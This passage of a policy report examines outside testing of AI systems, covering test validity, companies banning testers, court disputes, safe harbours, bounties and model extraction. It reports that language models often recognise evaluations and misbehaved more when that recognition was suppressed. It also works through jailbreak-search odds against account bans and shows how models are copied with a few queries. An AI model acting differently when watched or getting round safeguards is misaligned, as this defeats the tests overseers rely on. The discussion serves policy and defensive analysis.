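A test's precision depends partly on the number of cases. With 2,552 sepsis cases, Michigan could measure the detection rate to within two percentage points. A small hospital with 40 cases could measure it only to within about 15 points. That would still distinguish a detection rate of 33% from one of 80%, so the small clinic with 40 pneumonia X-rays could find out that a tool was very bad, but not that it was slightly worse than expected.

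### When the test differs from real use

Testers may examine a different version of a product from the one the public uses. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test, since they reached five of their six chatbots through developer interfaces. These interfaces let programmers query a model directly, possibly without the instructions and filters that the company adds to its own app. The researchers turned on web search to come closer to what voters see, but that may not have been enough, so their low score for Sonnet isn't firm evidence about the Claude app.

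A company with a poor result may raise the same objection. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 election officials and other experts rated about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 had told Californians that they could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public would not ask it about elections. Meta was right that the result didn't describe its own app, but other companies' public chatbots, such as Perplexity Labs and Poe, were using the model at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024).

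Testers can also change the test conditions without meaning to favor or harm anyone. In the EBU study, each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters removed the technical blocks that normally stop assistants from reading it, as Search Engine Journal notes. In normal use, an assistant that can't read those articles might give a worse answer, or it might rely on another source and avoid misquoting the broadcaster.

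A more serious problem is that a product can behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept emissions low during the test and let them rise on the road, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove cars with portable measuring equipment in the boot. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

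Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. Hand also describes language models as quite good at spotting evaluations.

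There is some evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising artificial scenarios, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Those tests were about harmful conduct, so they don't show that a chatbot takes more care over a voting question when it suspects a test.

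Testers who behave like ordinary customers have the advantage of being harder to detect. A single question about a registration deadline looks the same whether a voter or a researcher sends it, but three hundred versions from one account look much less natural, and anything sent through a test interface is plainly a test. The loan applicant and a regulator would therefore need to compare some of the interface's results with real decisions, as they would to catch a company that deliberately misleads its testers.

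### Access and repairs

Most of these testers used access that any customer could get. Unlike ordinary customers, they knew the right answers or had equipment to measure what the company hadn't reported.

| Tester | What it used | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Developer interfaces for five chatbots, and Meta's public chatbot | Anthropic later announced a source of official voting information for Claude, with no known link to the test |
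| States United | Public versions of ChatGPT and Google AI | Errors fell between rounds, for unknown reasons |
| EBU and BBC | Free consumer versions | The BBC found fewer significant problems in its second round, for unknown reasons |
| Michigan Medicine | A model it had as a customer, and its own patients' records | Epic overhauled the model the following year |
| West Virginia University | Cars on public roads, and portable measuring equipment | Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen had to offer US owners a buyback or repair |

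None of these testers needed a new legal right to get access, although some testers of online services risk breaking the terms they accepted. No test in the table covered a lender's model, which would give an anonymous applicant only a single decision.

Volkswagen is the clearest case of a test that led to a remedy, but the remedy depended on regulators. The university's researchers had found the fault but had no power to force a repair. The company first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel models for the following year.

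The cause of an improvement is harder to identify with chatbots, because developers change them all the time. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would direct people with questions about voting to official information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). This change addresses the kind of error the voting tests had found, but Anthropic had its own reasons to prepare for an election.

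A developer can do more with a test if it can see the individual answers. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by asking for the underlying data. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full results to researchers who ask, and the EBU published a guide for developers that sorts the errors it found by type. With the exact question, answer and date, a company can look for the cause of an error, and the tester can ask the same question again later.

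## Bans, contract terms and court disputes: what has happened to people who test

Testers who sign up as ordinary customers accept the company's terms of service. Companies have relied on these terms to warn testers, close their accounts and take them to court. Few cases are known, and nobody counts the accounts that companies close, so the cases are better evidence of what can happen to testers than of how often it happens.

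### What developers' terms forbid

The largest developers restrict many of the same activities in their consumer terms. The table compares OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, Anthropic's consumer terms and usage policy of 2025, and Google's terms of service of May 2024.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without Anthropic's prior authorisation, if the aim is harmful output | Forbidden outside Google's own safety and bug testing programmes |
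| Automated queries | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or output" | Forbidden unless the user has a developer key or other permission | Forbidden if they ignore machine-readable instructions |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden unless the law overrides the ban | Forbidden unless the law overrides the ban | Forbidden if the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, unless the law allows it |

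None of these rules mentions benchmarks, though some database companies forbade their customers to publish them. The woman with the new medicine can type her question thirty times and post the answers without breaking any rule in the table. OpenAI also welcomes research on its developer interface in its publication policy, and doesn't require researchers to notify the company before publishing.

A user who had a script put 300 questions to the chat app would probably break OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. The user could run the same script through the developer interface, but that would test the model without the app's own instructions and filters. These terms therefore make large tests hardest on the version most people use.

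The ban on getting round safeguards can also catch careful users. Suppose a father wants to know whether a chatbot would help his daughter hide an eating disorder. He has to ask as she might, and rephrase the question if the chatbot refuses, because a determined teenager would. To the company, repeated rephrasing looks like an attempt to defeat the safeguard.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, is the review that Stanford HAI summarised in 2025. It covered seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere). Several had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but those promises mostly left out research on other faults, such as bias. The exceptions in the later terms are similarly limited and mainly protect testers whom the company has approved.

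### Warnings and closed accounts

Reid Southen, a film concept artist, tested Midjourney's image generator in late 2023 and found that it would produce near-copies of film frames, sometimes from prompts that named no film. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus write that Midjourney banned Southen after he posted his first results, and again when he opened another account. Around the same time, the company added a rule against using the service to try to violate copyright, with a permanent ban or legal action as possible penalties.

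Midjourney doesn't appear to have explained the ban publicly, but under its new rule, the person who asks for a copied image is at fault. That makes it almost impossible to test for copying with permission, since the only way to find out whether a generator copies films is to get it to copy one. As an artist, Southen had an interest in the result, but anyone could compare his images with the original frames. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over similar images in June 2025, and Midjourney replied that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

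OpenAI warned people who were doing much less. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in a long text before it answers. OpenAI hid this text and showed users only a summary. Ars Technica's *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model* (2024) reports that OpenAI emailed people who tried to uncover the hidden text, accusing them of circumventing safeguards and threatening to take away their access to the model. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed a programme at Mozilla that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. Another user reported getting a warning just for using the phrase "reasoning trace".

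When OpenAI launched the model, it had explained why it would hide the raw text from customers. It wanted to read that text for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user, and it thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make the text presentable. It didn't want to show customers the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. Those are reasons to hide the text, but they hardly justify warning a customer who asks about it. A patient who wants to know how a chatbot arrived at a dose is asking a sensible question, and she can't tell which wording will trigger an automatic warning.

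Companies have also objected to groups that pool many users' observations. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. It ended the project in 2021 after Facebook, Instagram's owner, told it that the data collection broke Facebook's terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat, but Facebook denied that it had meant to sue.

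That August, Facebook also disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose add-on collected the political adverts that volunteers saw. Facebook argued that the add-on gathered information about people who hadn't agreed to it, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The privacy concern was still fair for a social network, where one person's screen shows other people's posts, but it applies less to a patients' association that collects chatbot answers to invented questions.

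### Disputes over how testers got their evidence

A developer may also attack a test to discredit its results. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It attached examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued with long passages from the original. OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said that getting these results took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms, and that no normal user would see such output. The newspaper's lawyer answered that the supposed hacking was simply using the product to look for evidence.

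If OpenAI was right about the number of attempts, the examples are weak evidence of how often a customer would receive a copied article. But the Times was trying to show that the model could reproduce its articles, and even rare copies would show that. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead. OpenAI didn't sue the newspaper over the alleged hacking. The combined suits by authors and publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

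In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, alleging that it had broken X's terms of service and anti-hacking law. The group had used a scraping tool to collect posts from ten accounts that Twitter had reinstated, and estimated how much advertising money the accounts brought in. It had also obtained data through another organisation's login to a monitoring service. X blamed the group's reports for the loss of tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The group said X wanted to silence it.

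In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X's main loss came from advertisers who had read the reports, not from any burden scraping put on its computers, and X couldn't recover that loss through a contract claim. X appealed.

The ruling depended partly on what X had failed to show, and companies can write terms that remove the need to show it. In November 2024, X's new terms set a fixed price of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views beyond a daily limit, so X would not have to prove a loss. A patients' association couldn't view nearly enough posts to reach that limit, but an AI developer could write a similar clause for automated queries and set the limit much lower.

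### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a US federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. A company can also sue under the Act if it suffered certain losses, usually of at least $5,000 in a year. For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access. If it did, a researcher who opened an account under an invented name might be committing a crime.

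In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles of job-seekers and fake job adverts, which the sites' terms prohibited. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to declare that the Constitution protected them from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge held that breaking a website's terms isn't a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers therefore faced no risk of prosecution under it.

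A year later the Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. It said the question was whether the gates to a part of a computer are "up or down", meaning whether the person is allowed into that part, whatever their reason for entering.

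By that reasoning, a customer who asks a chatbot odd questions through her own account has entered through an open gate. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract can too. The risk is greater for someone the company has already banned. If she opens a second account under another name, as Southen did at Midjourney, the company can argue that it had revoked her authorisation.

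In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws and doesn't mention bias or bad medical advice. It also doesn't stop companies from suing.

Companies can sue for breach of contract even if a user hasn't violated the anti-hacking law. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 an appeals court found that this probably didn't violate that law. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. That was a commercial dispute over mass copying, whereas a patient who ran 300 questions would have caused almost no loss. She would be much more likely to lose her account than to be sued for damages.

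These rulings give the loan applicant little help, because she still can't lawfully put invented figures on a real application.

### Digital locks and the copyright exemptions

Another American law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass technical measures, such as the encryption on a film disc, that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the U.S. Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban.

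In the cycle that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI, and other researchers wanted to widen it to cover the trustworthiness of AI systems generally. The U.S. Copyright Office turned the request down in its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024). It found that common ways of testing a chatbot, such as sending it carefully worded prompts, fall outside section 1201. The obstacles that researchers described came from companies closing accounts and limiting usage on their own platforms, and an exemption wouldn't remove them.

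The Office took no position on whether such research was desirable. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said "it simply is not within the scope of 1201". The refusal therefore matters less to testers than it might seem, because they need no exemption to type a prompt if doing so doesn't bypass a digital lock. But a court could disagree with the Office, and the Office's view doesn't protect testers from being banned.

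Companies have tried to use section 1201 against automated queries. Google sued SerpApi, which sells automated access to Google's search results, and a judge dismissed the case in July 2026. Techdirt, which has been very critical of the suit, notes that the judge left Google free to refile. The outcome could affect people who use scripts to question hosted chatbots.

The next cycle is under way. Comments from supporters of new exemptions are due by 7 December 2026, comments from opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies by 22 March (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office has sorted the proposals into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair among them, and *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip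 Anime Content* (Van der Sar) describes a group of petitions about replacing discs and lost digital copies. None of these concerns AI research. Petitions closed in August, so if the remaining classes don't cover it either, researchers who want an exemption will have to wait for the following cycle, since the exemptions from this one run until October 2030.

The Office also intends to renew nearly all the existing exemptions, including one for good-faith security research. It could help someone who has to break a lock on her own device to look for a security flaw, but it doesn't cover testing whether the device gives accurate results. Another exemption lets academics at non-profit institutions mine texts and data, and Gayed reports that the Office confirmed they may bypass locks under it to compile data for training AI models. So American copyright policy is clearer about researchers who build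 a model than about those who test someone else's.

The only exemption the Office won't renew automatically lets hospitals and independent technicians access medical device software to make repairs. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, and Philips opposed it, arguing in part that manufacturers sell servicing software separately. The clinic doesn't need this exemption to test the tool on its old X-rays, because it can do that without breaking any lock. But if the test shows that the tool has gone wrong, anyone other than the vendor may need the exemption to examine its software.

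### Testing software used as evidence

People who challenge an AI system in court can ask the judge to order access that no customer would get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), examines what happens to these requests. The largest group of cases concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a mixed sample is to contain a suspect's DNA. In 24 proceedings, the parties disputed whether the defence could see the program's source code, and courts declined to order access in 21.

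A California court issued one of the refusals in 2015, in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*. It reasoned that the defence already understood the method, which patents and articles described, and that experts had tested the program, TrueAllele. Much of the evidence for this came from Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court was less willing to rely on the developer. It pointed out that Perlin had written six of the seven published validation studies it had before it, and ordered access to TrueAllele's code. The defence could also point to a rival program, FST. Experts who examined FST's code found that it dropped some weakly informative parts of the DNA, a step missing from the published description. Cen and colleagues report that this step could overstate the likelihood of guilt.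 The experts had seen FST's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. Without that order, Pickett's lawyers would have found it much harder to show why a description of TrueAllele wasn't enough.

The Wisconsin court that refused Eric Loomis access to the COMPAS algorithm thought he could already challenge his score sufficiently. He could see the score and check the answers and criminal record used to produce it, and earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate. The court did require future scores to come with a written warning to judges that the tool was proprietary, that its scores were based on group data and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. Defendants still couldn't find out whether these weaknesses had affected their own scores.

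The courts in *Loomis* and *Pickett* had very different ideas of what it takes to challenge a machine, though their rulings don't directly contradict each other. Loomis asked whether his sentence was fair, while Pickett's court had to decide whether new scientific evidence was reliable enough for a trial. Cen and colleagues argue that one person's inputs and output can't show whether a score reflects him, his group or a mismatch between the local population and the one used to build the tool. Even with a test interface, Loomis would have needed other people's records to find out whether COMPAS was accurate in Wisconsin.

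Companies often resist access by arguing that a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government said its visa office's software only displayed information, and the court refused the applicant access to officers' working notes. State Farm used the same argument when Black homeowners sued it over its handling of their insurance claims. UnitedHealth told patients that its nH Predict model only guided decisions about their care after they left hospital. But UnitedHealth had promised in its policies that physicians would decide, so the patients could sue for breach of contract by arguing that the model had made the decisions. Cen and colleagues mention reports that the model had an error rate of about 90%. That figure comes from denials that patients appealed, so the rate across all its decisions may be much lower.

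Even a litigant who wins access may struggle to use it. In the Times's case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers) on which the newspaper's lawyers could search its training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the machine had been handled. The newspaper then sent OpenAI nearly 500 million requests to admit particular facts, which OpenAI refused to answer. The dispute then turned to having OpenAI search for matching web addresses and six-word sequences. Whoever was at fault, the loss is a reason for testers to keep copies of their results on their own computers.

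### A rule for deciding who gets access

Cen and colleagues argue that a claimant in these cases faces a circular problem, because she needs access to get the evidence that would persuade the judge she needs it. They propose that judges settle such disputes in three steps.

The judge first compares what each side has, including the model, data, documents, user logs, expertise, computing power and technical tools. The claimant gets nothing more if she could prove her case with what she already has, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

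Next, the judge works out the least access that would let her reproduce the facts behind her claim. If a job applicant alleges that a hiring tool discriminates, this would probably mean permission to query the tool, details of how the employer uses it and perhaps a sample of real applications. The judge then compares this baseline with what she has asked for, and allows her request if:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

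The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is what the company might lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose baseline access would be worth $60,000 to the job applicant and carries a risk of $20,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3. She also asks for the model's weights, which raises the benefit to $400,000. If there is a 5% chance of a leak that would cost the company $10 million, the total risk rises to $520,000. The ratio falls to 0.77, so the judge refuses.

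In the last step, the company can offer a substitute, provided it is just as useful for her claim and has at least as good a ratio. A claimant can also improve the ratio by accepting safeguards from the start. If her expert agrees to examine the weights only on the company's computers, and this cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the total risk falls to $70,000 and the ratio rises to 5.7. A company unwilling to disclose anything could instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from its silence.

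The comparison's main weakness is that its inputs are hard to measure. Each side will bring an expert whose estimate of the cost of a leak favors that side, and the price of copying a model is a poor guide to its usefulness as evidence. An applicant might learn almost nothing about why the tool rejected her from weights that cost $100 million to train. An advantage is that a claimant who asks only for the baseline always passes the second step, because the two ratios are then equal. In a discrimination case that baseline includes queries, so the proposal comes close to a right to test for anyone who has filed a lawsuit with a valid claim.

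Court-ordered access would come late, though, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a judge rules. Companies can object, as Cen and colleagues note, that running a retired model is too costly or impossible. The loan applicant would do better with access in the weeks after she is refused the loan, before she has to decide whether to sue.

### Safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose a safe harbour in which companies would promise in advance not to sue testers and, separately, not to ban them. The promise not to sue would cover people who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. To make the promise not to ban work, a university or another independent body could vouch for researchers, or suspended researchers could appeal. Protection from bans matters more to most users, since companies have closed testers' accounts more readily than they have sued them.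 Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

It is hard to decide who is acting in good faith. A company that makes this decision itself can withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes, but letting testers decide would protect everyone, including people who use research as a cover for misuse. Longpre and colleagues therefore want someone other than the company to have a say. Brundage and colleagues would make protection depend on whether auditors follow established best practice, and want to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. That condition suits professionals, but it would not help the woman with the new medicine, who has never heard of best practice in auditing.

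Companies have raised other objections in these disputes. Facebook cited the privacy of people who hadn't agreed to take part, X complained of lost revenue, and OpenAI objected to deceptive prompts and wanted to keep its model's reasoning from competitors. A safe harbour could address most of these objections by requiring testers to use invented data, stay within volume limits and refrain from building a rival product. X's complaint is different because advertisers left over what the reports said, and a safe harbour would be worthless if it excluded tests whose findings lost the company money.

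The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most detailed safe harbour that large developers have accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to give some independent evaluators free access. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing or publishing, which rules out account closures as well as lawsuits.

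In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse other people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Apart from the reporting procedure, an ordinary customer could meet these conditions without any training. But the code protects evaluators who look for large-scale risks from these models, and the companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators.

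In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that a wider range of companies can adopt. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and agrees not to take legal action over that testing. The vendor of the clinic's X-ray tool could adopt the promise but is not obliged to. Even if it did, the clinic would still need to have the ban on publishing performance figures removed from its licence.

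## Misuse, jailbreak discovery, copying and gaming: what open testing costs

A law that stops companies from banning good-faith testers would also protect some people who only claim to be testing. They might want dangerous help from a chatbot, a free copy of a model, or a way to cheat a scoring system. Honest testing can also expose other people's data, and someone has to pay for the computing. But anyone with a chatbot account can already do much of this, so only the additional harm and expense count against a right to test.

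### Searching for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as helping someone make a weapon. An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, he has a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 95% chance after 3,000. He can usually do better, because he can learn from each refusal what to change next.

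The woman with the new medicine relies on the same arithmetic when she asks 300 versions of her question. So a company can't identify attackers just by counting queries, and has to look at what people ask.

Account bans make an attacker work harder to find a jailbreak. If about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, each account gives him only a 2% chance, and 1,000 attempts take 50 accounts. Opening that many takes time and leaves traces that the company can link. Limits on query rates also slow him down and give staff time to notice. Neither measure stops a patient attacker or works on a model that he can download and run himself.

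A right to test would help an attacker if it let him make 1,000 attempts from one account, although each attempt would be no more likely to work. The added risk therefore depends mostly on whether the law protects attempts to get around safeguards. A law that protected only ordinary questions would add almost no risk, but it would also do almost nothing to protect a father who rephrases a question about hiding an eating disorder to see whether the chatbot will eventually answer. A legislature could require companies to review a case like his before closing the account, but let them immediately ban people who seek help with weapons.

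Safeguards have become harder to defeat. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. They found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, finding one took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours is still not long for a determined expert, though an amateur would probably need much longer.

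A jailbreak can also affect customers who had nothing to do with it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed the reason was a way of jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company suspects that no model can yet resist every jailbreak.

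If so, outsiders will probably keep finding jailbreaks whether or not they have a legal right to test. Developers gain more from hearing about jailbreaks early than from discouraging people who would have reported them.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

Companies already act on this reasoning. Many run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. OpenAI will now pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes to people who find ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Anthropic lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, and expanded that programme in October (Claims Journal, *Anthropic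 Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026).

Outsiders sometimes find serious flaws that companies have missed. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open Anthropic standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. They did not report a break-in at Anthropic itself.

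These cases are weak evidence for a right held by ordinary users. The people involved were professionals, breaking into a company's computers goes far beyond sending queries to its product, and only the successes make the news. But the programmes do show that developers can invite strangers to attack their products without losing control of them, by setting rules and rewarding people who tell the company first.

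A patient who finds that a chatbot gives the wrong dose has no obvious claim to any of this money, so people need some other reason to test for everyday errors.

### When people find flaws faster than they can fix them

More testing produces more reports, and somebody has to deal with them. Software security offers a warning, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the state of Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, as analysed by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

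| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| – reported, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this analysis against Anthropic's dashboard and found it partly unfair. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported, the dashboard counts 629 (12%) for which maintainers have published a fix, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its analysis with an advertisement.

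Even by the higher count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws have no confirmed fix. Bad reports also take up time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

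Delays in repairing flaws have also become riskier. Researchers usually give a maintainer a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, others increasingly will too, so flaws no longer stay secret for months. So far, however, attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

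Most faults that end users find can be published without helping attackers. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a painkiller, publishing the error warns other patients, and the user who found it has no reason to wait 30 days. But attackers could use a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons, so a tester who finds one should tell the company first.

The burden of handling reports also depends on who receives them. Stenberg's project has to sort through findings about software it gives away, whereas a chatbot developer sells its product and can hire staff. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). A small X-ray vendor is closer to Stenberg's position. A right to test need not oblige a company to answer every report. One checked list of errors from a pharmacist would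 also take less time to handle than separate reports from 300 patients.

### Copying a simple model

A right to test could let a competitor copy a model, which researchers call model extraction. This can take only a few queries. The invented lender in the earlier example starts at 35 points, adds one for every £1,000 of income and subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt. A competitor could recover the whole model with three queries. Entering no income and no debt gives a score of 35, entering only £1,000 of income gives 36, and entering only £1,000 of debt gives 33.

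Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the same method works on logistic regression, a common type of model that returns a probability. With 20 inputs, the probability p is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β))

The x's are the applicant's data, the w's are the weights, and β is a constant. Rearranging gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β

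The tester chose the x's and can see p, so each query gives her one equation. The model has 21 unknowns (20 weights and β), so 21 queries are normally enough to solve for them. Stewart's proposed limit of 50 queries would therefore let one rejected applicant copy any model of this kind with up to 49 inputs, provided the lender shows exact probabilities.

If the lender returns only "yes" or "no", copying takes longer. The tester can start from a refused application and change one factor until the lender would approve it. She can find that point in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range, or in about 200 for all 20 factors if each can change the decision by itself. She would then know the approval rule, but not the exact probabilities. For some more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities as with them. As a compromise,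 the lender could round the scores, so that the equations give only approximate weights.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes, and a credit-scoring decision tree on BigML with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Each copy matched the original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, either attack would have cost less than a dollar.

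Explanations can speed up copying. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that give the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each input. If the invented lender tells an applicant how many points each £1,000 of income or debt is worth, she can work out the rest of the model from her score. Gradients also make more complex models much faster to copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of copying attacks, reports that Milli and colleagues' copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when the queries returned only the predicted digit.

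This matters for the clinic because some image tools highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result, and such a map can be a gradient explanation. Radiologists may find the map useful, but it gives someone trying to copy the model more information per query than a score does. The brief reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit reveal much less.

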